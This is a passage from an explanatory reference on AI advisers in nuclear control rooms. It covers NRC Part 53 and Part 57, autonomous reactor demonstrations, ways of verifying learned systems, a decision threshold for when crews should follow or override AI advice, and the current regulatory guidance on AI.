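| Switch to the sump, small leak | Hours | Crew | Crew |
| Vent the containment | Usually hours | Emergency director decides | Emergency director |

### Blocking and resetting

Plants already limit when a crew can stop a protective action. IEEE 603, an engineering standard that NRC regulations make binding on many plants, requires a protective action to run to completion once it has started. Only a deliberate act by an operator may then return the equipment to normal. Control rod insertion takes seconds, so nobody has time to intervene. Emergency injection counts as complete once the pumps have started and the valves have moved, and the crew can then take over.

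At many Westinghouse plants, a timer prevents the crew from resetting the injection signal for about a minute. After a reset, the automatic signal can't start injection again until someone closes the reactor trip breakers. If the leak gets worse in the meantime, the crew must notice and restart the pumps by hand. An AI adviser that recommends a reset is therefore recommending that people take over from the protection system, and that recommendation deserves much more scrutiny than most.

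Crews also have to block some protective actions in advance. During a planned shutdown, the reactor pressure must fall below the level that would normally start injection. Operators can block the injection signal, but only after the pressure has dropped below another limit, and the block lifts automatically when the pressure rises again. Fixed logic therefore limits the crew's veto to conditions in which the designers thought it safe. The NRC's new rule, Part 53, requires the control interface to show automatically which safety systems are bypassed.

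### Plants that need no operator action

Part 53 goes much further, requiring applicants to state how they assign each safety function to human action, automation, active or passive safety features, or the inherent characteristics of the reactor. It also divides plants into two classes. Individually licensed operators run "interaction-dependent-mitigation" plants, which rely on people to limit the consequences of some accidents. "Self-reliant-mitigation" plants, which don't rely on people for this, can use "generally licensed reactor operators" instead. The NRC decides a plant's class when it approves the operating licence, according to eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*.

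CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations, lists the five criteria for a self-reliant plant. The plant must meet the rule's safety limits without counting on any human action. Its risk assessment and the analysis that assigns safety functions must reach the same result. Credible human errors must not be able to disable the safety features, and equipment failures must not require anyone to operate those features by hand. Finally, the accident analysis must not identify any important human action that the plant needs for defence in depth, the principle that safety should not depend on a single layer of protection.

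The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked for a time limit, so that a plant might qualify if it needed no intervention for 72 hours or seven days. The NRC (2026) refused in its replies to public comments, calling such a limit arbitrary and insisting that the plant reach a defined end state without credited human action. This is stricter than an ordinary grace period, because a reactor that stayed safe for three days but then needed someone to refill a tank wouldn't qualify on that basis alone.

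The NRC was less clear about software. Another commenter wanted the rule to list digital software and controls among the acceptable ways to protect against human error. The NRC declined because it wanted "highly robust mechanisms", such as inherent features of the design. But elsewhere in the same document, it lets applicants choose whether to meet the criteria through automation, inherent characteristics or another method. An applicant could therefore propose software, but would have to show that it was as dependable as the rule requires.

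The rule grants a general licence, without an application, to anyone who holds the relevant job at a self-reliant plant and meets the conditions, including an NRC-approved training and examination programme. The plant reports the names of its generally licensed operators once a year. The NRC sets no special medical requirements for these operators because it expects them to have little effect on safety.

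They must still be able to understand the plant's data and evaluate emergency conditions, shut the reactor down, direct maintenance and operations staff, carry out their part of the emergency plan and notify the authorities. They must also comply with the technical specifications and limits on radioactive releases, and they can approve an emergency departure from the licence. The plant needs enough of them to monitor a fuelled reactor continuously. Therefore, even a plant that does not rely on human action to mitigate an accident must have someone responsible for the plant.

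### Remote and autonomous operation

That person need not be at the plant. NRC's *Part 53*, the agency's summary of the rule, lists the removal of an "onsite" limitation so that remote facilities can carry out operations and maintenance. One commenter pointed out that the draft required generally licensed operators to be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they were, but did not require this of operators at plants that depend on their operators. The NRC agreed that this was a gap and extended the requirement to both classes, but the rule does not give operators a matching right to stop a shutdown.

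An operator may hold licences for reactors at several sites if they all belong to the same employer. A self-reliant plant should be able to tolerate losing its connection to a distant control room, since no safety function depends on that connection. An interaction-dependent plant would rely partly on the connection for safety, so an applicant would need a convincing plan for its failure.

The NRC says the key point is whether a plant relies on the operator for safe operation, not how autonomous it is. This test is sensible because a highly automated plant may still need a person at one critical moment, while a simple reactor with hardly any computers may need nobody.

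A separate proposal for microreactors and other low-consequence designs, Part 57, goes further. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the NRC published it on May 1, 2026 and took comments until June 15. The NRC says it would let applicants include design features and programmes for off-site or autonomous operation. Power Magazine reports that it could allow one licensed operator to oversee a whole fleet. One person could probably oversee many reactors during normal operation, but an earthquake or a faulty software update might disrupt several at once.

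### What Purdue and China have shown

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how a team from the laboratory, Purdue University and the University of Illinois worked from Idaho Falls to adjust the power of PUR1, a small research reactor at Purdue in Indiana. The team linked computers in Idaho, the reactor and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. It began with a digital control loop, then added a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial and error and ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The system moved an auxiliary control rod to smooth out small changes in power, and nobody on site moved a rod by hand.

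The demonstration supports using AI for ordinary power control with independent safety systems able to override it, which is close to the use Bye considers most plausible, but it did not test emergency response. The reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout and, according to the laboratory, had "the final say". The announcement reports no trial with a failed sensor, a lost connection or an accident in progress, and it gives no figures for how accurately the model held the power. PUR1's licence allows only about 12 kilowatts of heat, so even one second after shutdown its fuel would give off no more than about 700 watts, less than a hair dryer uses.

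China's plan is broader but at an earlier stage. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is developing the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES) to breed fuel, transmute spent fuel and generate power. Its core is subcritical, so the chain reaction needs neutrons from a particle accelerator and stops when the accelerator's beam is off, though the fuel still produces decay heat.

In July 2026, the academy's Institute of Modern Physics presented a road map for using AI at every stage of the system's life. *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026) lists five layers: shared data, models of the physics, control of physical systems, coordination between AI agents, and continuous evolution. The project's technical director, He Yuan, says that combining data with physics-based models and expert knowledge should help reconcile opaque AI with strict nuclear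 safety requirements. The institute is right to make this problem central, but the road map is still a plan, and the facility meant to verify the technology is under construction. It is unclear from the announcement whether AI would ever control a protective action. Continuous evolution would be a particular problem for such actions, because every change to the software could invalidate earlier tests.

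### Does trust in fixed logic carry over to AI?

Engineers trust the protection system because of what they can show about it, and they can't yet show the same things about most learned systems. This weakens the otherwise reasonable argument that plants already let machines act alone, so they should let better machines do so too. Part 53 doesn't rule that out. Its definition of automation covers any device or system that accomplishes a function or task, including both relays and neural networks.

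Take a trip signal that uses four sensors and acts when any two of them cross the limit. There are only 16 combinations of sensor states, and an engineer can confirm that the logic trips the reactor in the right 11. If each sensor independently fails to respond with probability *p*, the signal fails only when at least three sensors do:

*P(failure) = 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴*

If *p* is 1%, the result is about four in a million. The weak point is the assumption that the sensors fail independently. A manufacturing defect common to all four would invalidate the calculation, which is why designers like to use different kinds of equipment.

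A learned system is much harder to check in this way. The neural network in NuHF-Claw, the Tsinghua advisory system, takes 33 plant measurements as input. If each could take only ten values, there would be 10³³ combinations, even without counting how the readings change over time. Having several networks vote wouldn't help much either, because four copies of one network that receive the same readings will make the same mistake, and different networks trained on the same simulator may share many of its errors.

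Engineers could instead test the network on a large sample of accidents. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a million demands, they would need about three million independent test runs without a failure. Computers might be able to run that many tests, but the result would apply to simulated accidents and not necessarily to real ones. Engineers can also prove that some small networks stay within set bounds, which is promising for a controller with a few inputs.

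Bye distinguishes conventional machine learning from language models. Engineers can to some extent validate that a machine-learning algorithm gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, and so treat it much like other software. He thinks language models can't in principle be fully trusted, because they may hallucinate. The distinction is useful, but an algorithm that gives consistent output can still be consistently wrong.

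Fixed logic can also fail because its specification is wrong. At Fukushima, the circuit that signalled the isolation condenser's valves to close worked as specified, but the specification was wrong for that accident. Testing can show that equipment meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. A learned system has the same problem, and it is also difficult to find out what it will do.

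A plant could still get some benefit from AI without relying on it for safety. Bye mentions a proposal by R. Winther about whether AI can be used safely even if the AI itself isn't safe. One answer is to base the whole safety claim on conventional systems and allow the AI only to add protection. Software that recognised a developing leak might trip the reactor before the pressure reached the fixed limit, but it couldn't block or reset the conventional systems. Its false alarms would cause unnecessary trips, which disturb the plant and can expose other faults, so the software would need a low false-alarm rate. If it missed a leak, the plant would still have the protection it has now.

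Tripping the reactor is better suited to control by machines alone than most other emergency actions. Starting injection or switching to the sump at the wrong time can do harm, so AI shouldn't have sole authority over those actions on present evidence.

### Must people remain?

Bye argues that ordinary power plants need human operators because some of the designers' assumptions will always turn out to be false, and somebody has to deal with the results. He adds that AI could make this worse if engineers use it to design plants and its models rest on bad assumptions, because operators would have to handle the hidden faults. He is open to fully autonomous reactors where the worst possible accident would do little harm, such as on a satellite, on the moon or underground in a remote place.

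The best argument for leaving some emergency actions to machines alone comes from passive safety. If gravity and natural circulation can cool the fuel, an operator may have nothing useful to do and might close the wrong valve out of worry. A designer who has made the plant safe against human error has good reason not to give people new ways to interfere. This argument is persuasive for accidents the designer has analysed. But the isolation condensers at Fukushima also worked by gravity, and they still needed their valves to be open.

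People don't always catch a bad assumption either. At Chernobyl in 1986, the emergency shutdown briefly increased the reactor's power because of how its control rods were built. The operators who pressed the button didn't know this could happen, so a veto wouldn't have helped them. Human judgement helps with a design error only if the crew has some evidence of it and a practical alternative.

Part 53 accommodates Bye's view to a small extent. Every plant, including a self-reliant one, must make engineering expertise available to its operators for situations that their training and procedures don't cover. The NRC refused an industry request to drop the requirement that the engineer have an engineering or science degree, although the rule accepts a professional engineer's licence instead. The engineer can be off site, and a telephone call to a good one may be enough in a slow accident at a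 plant with large safety margins.

Keeping operators skilled is the harder problem. Bainbridge's worry about unpractised operators applies most strongly to a self-reliant plant, which would need them only in an accident its designers had not foreseen. The NRC lets generally licensed operators maintain their proficiency on a simulator, which is probably better practice than watching a reactor that hardly ever needs them. Bye proposes what he calls a "wild idea", in which a language model gives operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them thinking. Nobody should try this during a real emergency, but it could work well in training.

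## When should operators follow AI advice, and when should they override it?

Operators should follow AI advice when it is likely enough to be right, given the harm it would do if it were wrong. The required likelihood varies enormously. A crew can reasonably act on a doubtful warning that a valve is shut, because checking the valve would do almost no harm if the warning were wrong. It should be nearly certain before turning off water that may be keeping the fuel covered. The decision rule developed here is this reference's own synthesis, not an established standard. Its formula comes from medicine, and most of its safeguards come from procedures that reactor crews already use.

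### How sure is sure enough?

Let *p* be the chance that a piece of advice is right. Let *F* be the extra loss if the crew follows it and it is wrong, and *R* the extra loss if the crew rejects it and it is right. Following the advice has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, and rejecting it has an expected loss of p × R. Following is better when:

*p > F / (F + R)*

If following wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice, the advice only has to be more likely right than wrong to be worth following. If following wrong advice is nine times as bad as rejecting right advice, the advice must be more than 90% likely to be right. If rejecting right advice is 99 times as bad as following wrong advice, the advice only has to be more than 1% likely to be right.

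Doctors can use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's original threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing *B* with *R* and *H* with *F* gives the formula above. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* illustrates how much the threshold can vary. A doctor may treat suspected malaria even when it isn't very probable, because malaria can kill quickly, but wants near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

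The medical model assumes that no further test is available. In a control room, the crew should therefore make any useful check first and apply the formula when checking has to stop. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same thing in both the probability and the losses. An engineer who raised *F* because the software seemed unreliable would make a similar mistake, since *p* already accounts for unreliability.

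### Advice to stop injection

Suppose emergency injection starts after a reactor trip, and the AI system reports that injection is unnecessary and recommends stopping it. If the crew follows this advice and there is a leak, the fuel may overheat, whereas rejecting correct advice means the pumps run longer than necessary.

A needless injection usually does little damage. The NRC's *Issue 8*, a review of the problem at pressurised water reactors, found that the cold water stresses the injection nozzles and that the plant must remove the extra boron before restarting. The NRC's *IE Circular No. 78-05, Inadvertent Safety Injection During Cooldown* describes a case at Salem Unit 1, where water at 61 °F (16 °C) entered a reactor averaging 403 °F (206 °C). The reactor's supplier had told the plant that the nozzles could take 50 injections of even colder water without excessive stress.

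If *F* is 1,000 and *R* is 10, in any unit of harm, *p* must exceed a threshold of 1,000/1,010, or about 0.990. These values are invented, but weak advice would also fall short at other values of *F*. The threshold is 0.909 if *F* is 100 and 0.999 if *F* is 10,000.

The crew's procedure already has a test for when to stop injection, so the crew doesn't have to trust the screen to reach 99% confidence. Rochester Gas and Electric's *SI Termination*, an old procedure from the Ginna plant in New York State, lists four conditions that must all hold before the crew stops injection. The limits are stricter when high pressure or radiation in the containment may be distorting the gauge readings.

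| What the crew checks | Normal limit | Limit when gauges may be distorted |
|---|---|---|
| Margin to boiling at the core exit | Above zero on the plant's chart | A separate line on the chart |
| Heat removal through intact steam generators | Feedwater above 200 gallons a minute, or level above 5% in at least one | The same flow, or level above 25% |
| Reactor pressure | Above 1,625 psi, and steady or rising | Above 1,825 psi, and steady or rising |
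| Pressuriser level | Above 5% | Above 30% |

At Three Mile Island, the pressure condition alone would have kept the pumps running.

The AI's advice is that injection started needlessly and is now safe to stop. Only the second claim affects the fuel's safety, and the four conditions test it directly. If instruments that bypass the AI system show that all four hold, the crew can stop injection, and the software's only role is to prompt that check. If any condition fails, the crew should leave the pumps on, whatever confidence level the software reports.

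An independent check can raise the chance that the advice is correct above the threshold. Suppose that chance starts at 95%, and the check agrees with correct advice 95% of the time and with wrong advice 5% of the time. If the check agrees, the chance rises to 99.7%. But if the check uses the same faulty gauge as the software and agrees with wrong advice 80% of the time, its agreement raises the chance only to 95.8%, which is still below the threshold.

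Calling injection "needless" could lead a crew to skip the check. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required plants to put criteria for stopping injection in their emergency procedures, but crews at Surry Unit 2 in August 1980 and H. B. Robinson in January 1981 stopped it in less than two minutes, which seemed to the NRC too short for a thorough check. Its analysis of the Robinson event found that the operator would use the criteria only if he had first decided that the injection wasn't spurious. He had to decide that from judgement and experience alone, and the NRC thought crews might need a diagnostic tool. An AI adviser could be that tool, but if it wrongly called the injection spurious, the crew would bypass the four conditions. The crew should have to meet those conditions before stopping injection, regardless of what anyone thinks started the pumps.

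Meeting the conditions doesn't prove there is no leak. *EOP-TRIP-3 — SI Termination*, a page of study notes for operator exams, describes a leak at the top of the pressuriser with the pressure steady at 1,450 psi, the water 10 °F below boiling and the level rising through 30%. Those readings satisfy that plant's criteria, yet the pressure will fall once the crew reduces injection. The same readings would fail the pressure condition at Ginna, so an adviser that used another plant's limits could give bad advice even if it cited them correctly. Crews need to keep checking the margin to boiling and the pressuriser level after the pumps stop.

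### Why accuracy isn't *p*

A supplier may truthfully advertise software as 99% accurate even when most of its alerts are false. For example, a fault might be present in one case out of 1,000, and a detector might find it 95% of the time and raise a false alert in 1% of the cases without it. In 100,000 cases, the detector would correctly flag 95 of the 100 with the fault and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 without it. Only 95 of its 1,094 alerts, or about 8.7%, would be right, although 99% of all its answers would be correct.

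The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *b* is the share of cases with the fault, *s* the share of real faults that the detector finds and *f* its false-alert rate, then:

*p = (s × b) / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]*

*Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) explains that people expect a positive result from a seemingly accurate system to mean the event is probable because they forget how rare the event is. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for systems that screen large populations, where a flag means very little once the expected false flags far outnumber the true ones.

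An alert that is right 8.7% of the time can still be worth checking. If ignoring a real fault would be 100 times as bad as making an unnecessary check, the crew should check whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 1%. But it is hard to keep crews responding this way. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how designers set alarm limits low to avoid missing anything, which makes most alarms false, and users then respond more slowly or less often. A plant that wants crews to act on low-probability alerts should make the required response very quick and easy, such as a glance at one flow reading.

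The base rate favours advice to stop safety injection. Needless starts were common in the 1970s, particularly at Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox plants. If 98 out of 100 starts were needless, a program that called every start needless would be 98% accurate and would miss every real accident. Crews generally stopped unneeded injections within one to eight minutes, after checking other instruments, and the NRC worried that repetition might lead them to stop one that the core needed. Before a plant relies on advice to stop injection, it therefore needs to know how often that particular advice is wrong, including how often the software gives it during real leaks.

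### How many errors get through

If a share *e* of the advice is wrong and the crew catches a share *c* of those errors, the share of wrong advice that the crew acts on is:

*e × (1 − c)*

If 6% of the AI's advice is wrong, crews that catch 90% of the errors will act on wrong advice in 0.6% of cases. Crews that catch 30% will do so in 4.2% of cases, seven times as often with the same software. Experiments on how people rely on machines suggest that a plant shouldn't assume its own crews will catch 90%.

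*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides error-catching into three requirements: the error must be detectable, the overseer must be able to identify it, and the available interventions must work. If each requirement is met 90% of the time, independently of the others, the crew deals with only 73% of the errors, and 1.6% of the advice is still both wrong and harmful. More training may improve the overseer's ability to identify errors, but it won't help much if the gauge that would contradict the advice is broken.

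The 6% comes from Bye's contrast between 94% correct answers and failure rates near one in a million. If the crew's checking had to close that gap alone, the crew could miss no more than one in 60,000 wrong recommendations, which is unachievable. But the 6% is a rate per answer, while the risk of core damage is usually stated per year and depends on several layers of protection.

A rough calculation shows how much the crew and later checks matter. Suppose a reactor has a leak that needs injection once in 1,000 years, the AI wrongly recommends stopping injection in 6% of such leaks, the crew misses the error 10% of the time, and later checks fail to correct it 5% of the time. Multiplying these gives about a 0.3 in a million chance per year of an uncorrected error. If the later checks use the AI's own data, they may fail whenever the advice does, which would raise the chance twentyfold to 6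 in a million. If the crew also always defers to the AI, it reaches 60 in a million.

An AI adviser that is 94% accurate could still be acceptable, and Bye seems to allow for this. He wants the total system to meet the same requirements whatever technology it uses, and he asks whether an adviser that only suggests possible causes would have to be right every time.

### Time for a check

A check is worth making only if the crew can finish it and still act in time. In the small leak described earlier, the crew has more than three hours before it must switch the pumps to the sump. It can compare the AI's recommendation with the tank gauges, ask the shift technical advisor to do the same and still have time to spare. After a large break, it has about 15 minutes, which is enough to check the gauges but not for a long discussion. When a pressuriser spray valve sticks open, the crew may have only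 seconds. It should then close the valve without checking the advice first, since it can reopen the valve if the advice was wrong.

The risk of delay also depends on whether the crew is starting or stopping injection. Crews can almost always wait to stop it, because the core is safer with the pumps running while they check. The NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) made this a rule for Westinghouse plants 17 days after the accident at Three Mile Island. If low pressure had started high-pressure injection, crews had to keep it running until either both low-pressure pumps had delivered sufficient flow for 20 minutes, or high-pressure injection had run for at least 20 minutes and the water throughout the reactor's loops was at least 50 °F (28 °C) below boiling. If the water later came within 50 °F of boiling, they had to restart high-pressure injection.

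Sometimes time runs out before the crew completes the check. The crew then has to apply the threshold to what it knows, and a reversible choice is usually better.

### Defaults for different kinds of advice

A crew can accept advice, modify it or override it. Modifying is useful because an adviser can identify the problem correctly but recommend the wrong remedy. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing industrial advice from language models, therefore separately scores the model's understanding of the hazard, its choice of action and the physical consequences. It requires only enough understanding to justify the action, much as symptom-based procedures do.

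In the earlier example of the nearly empty storage tank, the AI recommended refilling it from the fire main. The crew could agree that the tank needs water but reject the fire main if borated water is available elsewhere. To decide, they need only check the tank gauge and ask whether there is another source of borated water.

The defaults below apply the threshold to five kinds of advice. The crew can depart from any of them if evidence from the accident justifies it.

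| Advice | Example | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the next step of the procedure in use | Start an injection pump that has failed to start | Accept, once the conditions for the step hold |
| Choose a procedure | Go to the procedure for a broken steam generator tube | Accept if two independent readings support the diagnosis |
| Add a protection | Trip the reactor | Accept, unless the action has a known way of doing harm |
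| Remove a protection | Stop injection or reset its signal | Override, unless the procedure's own criteria hold |
| Do something no procedure covers | Refill the tank from the fire main | Hold, and have the technical support centre examine it |

Advice that matches the current procedure adds little risk, since the crew would have taken the step anyway. The most likely error is in the timing, which the crew should be able to catch by checking the conditions written into the step.

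Choosing a procedure is riskier because a wrong choice affects everything that follows. *Functional Recovery Procedure* (2009), from the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland, provides a good option when the crew and the software disagree. Like the function-restoring procedures described earlier, it doesn't depend on a diagnosis. So if the supervisor believes that a pipe is leaking and the AI attributes the problem to a steam generator tube, the crew doesn't have to settle the question while the water level is falling. The crew can return to an event-specific procedure once it has identified a single event and every safety function meets its criteria. This approach is much safer than following a wrong diagnosis, though it may be slower than following a correct one.

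AI advice to override an automatic safety feature should, by default, meet the same conditions that good procedures already set for operators' own ideas. Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Power Plant allows crews to override these features only to support a threatened safety function or when the procedure directs it. The NRC's 1979 bulletin similarly told operators not to override them unless their continued operation would make the plant unsafe. It also told operators not to base a decision on a single reading if another could confirm it. An AI recommendation based mainly on the pressuriser level would fail that test, even if the software had many other inputs.

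The crew has no written criteria for checking advice that goes beyond every procedure, and the people approving it may also have to authorise a departure from the licence. The technical support centre should ask how the plant should respond within the next few minutes if the advice is right, and what reading would make the crew stop. If possible, it should start with a small step that the crew can undo. But if the fuel will be uncovered in 20 minutes and every approved option has failed, rejecting a remedy that works is as bad as trying one that makes things worse. *F* and *R* are then equal, so the threshold falls to 50%, and an untested idea with a fair chance of working is worth trying.

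### When adding protection does harm

Much of this amounts to accepting advice to add protection more readily than advice to remove it. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) similarly advises operators dealing with gas leaks to trigger a safety barrier when the software's estimate is very uncertain, because this adds no risk and an independent emergency shutdown system remains as the last layer. In a reactor, that reasoning works well for dropping the control rods but less well for pumping in water, which can itself do damage.

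Overcooling is one way this happens, because cold water can crack a reactor vessel that is still under high pressure. The NRC's bulletin used a threat to the vessel as its example of a good reason to stop injection. Protecting the core still comes first, and Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Power Plant puts a 25 °F (14 °C) margin to boiling ahead of concern about thermal shock. The plant also warns crews not to feed a steam generator that has boiled dry if the other one still contains water, so advice to add water would be wrong in that case even though it sounds protective.

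Overfilling is a problem mainly after a steam generator tube breaks. Injection keeps the reactor's pressure up and pushes more water through the break, and a steam generator that fills completely can release radioactive water through its safety valves. The crew therefore has to stop injection once the conditions for stopping are met, and delay now does more harm. If *R* rises from 10 to 200 while *F* stays at 1,000, the threshold falls from 99% to 83%. The crew should still make the check, but promptly, and then act on the result. Filling the pressuriser completely is also hazardous because the pressure can then swing rapidly. Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Power Plant permits it only to keep the water below boiling.

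Venting the containment protects the building but releases radioactive gas, so it both adds and removes protection. Operators should apply the default for removing a protection and leave the decision to the emergency director. A release can also start by accident. In 1979 the NRC told plants to make sure that resetting a safety signal wouldn't open a path out of the containment, so operators should check which valves will move before following AI advice to reset a signal.

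Even starting a spare pump can make things worse. If the first pump failed because debris blocked its supply, the spare may fail the same way, leaving the plant with neither. Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Power Plant tells its crews to find the cause of the first failure before starting the spare. It also limits the use of equipment inside the containment when hydrogen there exceeds 4%, because a spark could ignite the gas.

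The default still works in these cases if the plant lists its exceptions. Operators should readily accept advice to trip the reactor. They should usually accept advice to add cold water too, within limits on temperature and level. They should scrutinize advice that would open the containment or risk the last working pump as closely as advice to remove a protection.

### Can a crew really use this?

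No crew can estimate losses and divide them while alarms are sounding, so the plant has to do the arithmetic beforehand and give the crew conditions it can read off gauges. Doctors don't generally make such calculations either. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that clinicians' actual thresholds often differ from the calculated ones, partly because people don't weigh risks as the theory assumes. Gaube and colleagues allow for interventions that policy sets in advance and for those that people work out on the spot. For stopping injection, the case for setting the rule in advance is very strong, and plants have had such rules since 1979.

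A fixed rule can be wrong too. The 20-minute wait was easy to follow, but it could keep cold water running into a vessel that no longer needed it, and the bulletin had to make an exception for vessel integrity. The later Ginna criteria have no wait and rely on the state of the plant. Engineers can correct a rule this way after a simulator trial or an event elsewhere, which is a good reason to write it down where people can criticise it.

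The other objection is that nobody knows *p* for a rare accident. To show with 95% confidence that advice to stop injection is right more than 99% of the time, a plant would need about 300 test cases of that advice with no errors. A simulator can supply them, but only for accidents it models correctly.

The software's own confidence is a poor guide to whether operators should follow its advice. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026), a paper on rotating machinery, points out that scores calculated from a model's own output do not reliably reveal answers that are both confident and wrong. *ADMITBench* warns that wrong advice given with high confidence can add to automation bias.

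The crew often doesn't need an exact value for *p*. Suppose engineers can say only that *p* is between 70% and 98%. That whole range is below the 99% threshold for stopping injection and far above the 1% threshold for checking a valve. The uncertainty matters when the threshold falls inside the range, as the 83% threshold for the broken tube does. In that case, better evidence about this particular accident would help the crew much more than a more precise average from the test programme.

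Operators can best check AI advice against something the software can't influence. The machinery paper gets better results by comparing the model's answer with an external physical constant. Reactor crews can use the boiling point of water in a similar way, since it depends only on pressure, even in an accident nobody has seen before. Gauges can still be wrong, so Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Power Plant tells crews to use at least two independent indications when available, and several temperature readings when cold injection water may be affecting some sensors.

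## What do regulators require of AI in control rooms?

Nuclear regulators have written hardly any binding rules specifically for AI in control rooms. An AI adviser has to meet the general rules on plant equipment, procedures and training, much as a new alarm panel would. Most of what regulators have published about AI is discussion, research or plans for guidance, which is not legally binding. The European Union's binding law on AI has an article on human oversight, but it is doubtful whether that article covers an AI adviser in a reactor control room.

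### What three regulators wrote in 2024

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC jointly wrote the most detailed statement, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). It sorts uses of AI into four regions, according to how much harm a failure could do and how much the software does without people. Only the region four example in the table is the regulators' own.

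| | AI informs a person, who decides | AI decides, with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region one: a search tool for old maintenance reports | Region two: software that schedules routine work on the turbine |
| Failure could significantly affect safety | Region three: an adviser that diagnoses a leak | Region four: AI that optimises control and protection |

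The paper opens by stating that it contains neither requirements nor guidance from any of the three agencies. A plant therefore can't violate it or cite it as proof that a design is acceptable. If one regulator accepts a use of AI, the other two may still refuse it.

In region three, the regulators want robust verification of the software's output, because an unnoticed error could significantly affect safety. Unlike in region four, people can check the output in a reasonable time, so an adviser's region depends partly on how fast the accident develops. Advice on switching to the sump in a small leak would belong in region three, but advice on a stuck spray valve would be closer to region four. An owner who classified the adviser by its slow accidents would need a separate argument for the fast ones.

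The paper also considers a plant that wants to use AI in the control room to help operators make decisions. The regulators know of "no specific standards" for this. They would expect the plant to find the closest existing standards, on control rooms, software and the classification of safety functions, and identify where they don't fit. The plant would cover the gaps with other measures, which could be AI-based techniques or conventional systems to which the standards fully apply. This approach is sensible, but it leaves the plant to set many of the criteria its own system must meet.

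The regulators prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can analyse how it fails. An owner should therefore expect to explain why a neural network is better than readable rules like those in EGIS. A neural network is probably no better at matching a procedure's conditions to gauge readings, but it may be better at recognising an accident from dozens of changing measurements.

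CNSC, ONR and NRC acknowledge that nobody yet has a way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. A plant's owner can count how often an AI adviser is wrong in simulated accidents, but using that count like a pump's failure rate in the plant's risk assessment requires a further argument that real accidents will resemble the simulated ones. The regulators' approach is to make the surrounding system dependable. If conventional equipment limits the AI's output to a safe range, its unknown failure rate matters less. This works well for a controller that adjusts one valve but poorly for diagnosis, because the limits can't exclude an answer such as "false start", which is legitimate in general but disastrous during a leak.

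The paper's discussion of human factors consists mostly of questions. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and notice when it malfunctions, which they can't do with a neural network. The regulators worry that operators may constantly second-guess the software or stop checking it. They ask how people will monitor its performance and how anyone will know when a person needs to step in. They suggest displaying uncertainty and adding alarms for doubtful performance, but don't set a limit for either.

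### The NRC's review of its own rules

In June 2023 the NRC began reviewing whether its rules were adequate for AI. The resulting report, published in October 2024, examined its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations but are not binding. According to the NRC's summary, the report found the framework "generally sufficient", though some areas may need clarification.

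The Southwest Research Institute, which did the analysis, examined whether AI could be used within the scope of each guide, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow this, and whether it gave reviewers an adequate basis for judging the AI, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. The largest category concerns periodic testing and monitoring, which the guides assume a technician does.

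The category most relevant to the control room covers training and human factors. If AI takes over some of the operators' tasks, it is unclear whether training should cover only the controls that people still operate, and whether the AI should have switches for handing control back to them. These questions matter more for software that runs equipment than for an adviser, which leaves the crew with every control it had before. Crews that use an adviser need to practise recognising wrong advice in training, which the published account of this category doesn't mention.

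The review's main finding, that AI conflicts with the rules chiefly where they imply that a person will act, has a similar limitation. Most of the regulations require only that a person or a machine complete an action. An AI that only gives advice easily complies with both kinds of rule, because the operator still carries out the action. But that is also true when a crew habitually defers to the AI, so a rule can be formally satisfied even after the crew has stopped making the decision.

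The regulations require physics-based calculations in the models used to show that emergency cooling will work, so a plant couldn't substitute a neural network's forecast in that part of its safety analysis. This requirement doesn't stop the technical support centre from consulting such a forecast during an accident.

The institute recommended writing new general guides rather than rewriting dozens of old ones. It also wanted AI systems to detect inputs very different from their training data, identify anomalous outputs and keep errors from spreading.

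### What the NRC has done since

An NRC working group took up these recommendations and considered nine ways to proceed, as reported in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025). The group preferred five: technical reports, research letters, interim guidance for NRC staff, a desk guide and a single regulatory guide for AI. The four it liked least were writing a new binding rule, leaving everything as it is, revising the old guides one by one and relying on the general AI standards of professional societies.

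None of the five preferred options would impose binding requirements on plants. This is a reasonable approach, since a rule takes years to write and the software changes in months, but it makes the process harder for whoever applies first. Dennis acknowledged that without guidance, both the applicant and the reviewer struggle to tell whether an application is complete, and recommended early meetings and draft reports.

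Progress in 2026 was mostly on software that monitors equipment for wear. The NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a draft report on a tabletop exercise for discussion in March. Researchers from Argonne and Sandia national laboratories had worked with the NRC on a trial safety analysis of machine learning for this kind of monitoring. In May, the NRC (2026) presented a way to decide how much scrutiny a monitoring tool deserves, based on how important the equipment is to safety, whether the tool describes, diagnoses or predicts, what the tool's failure could cause, and how proven the technology is.

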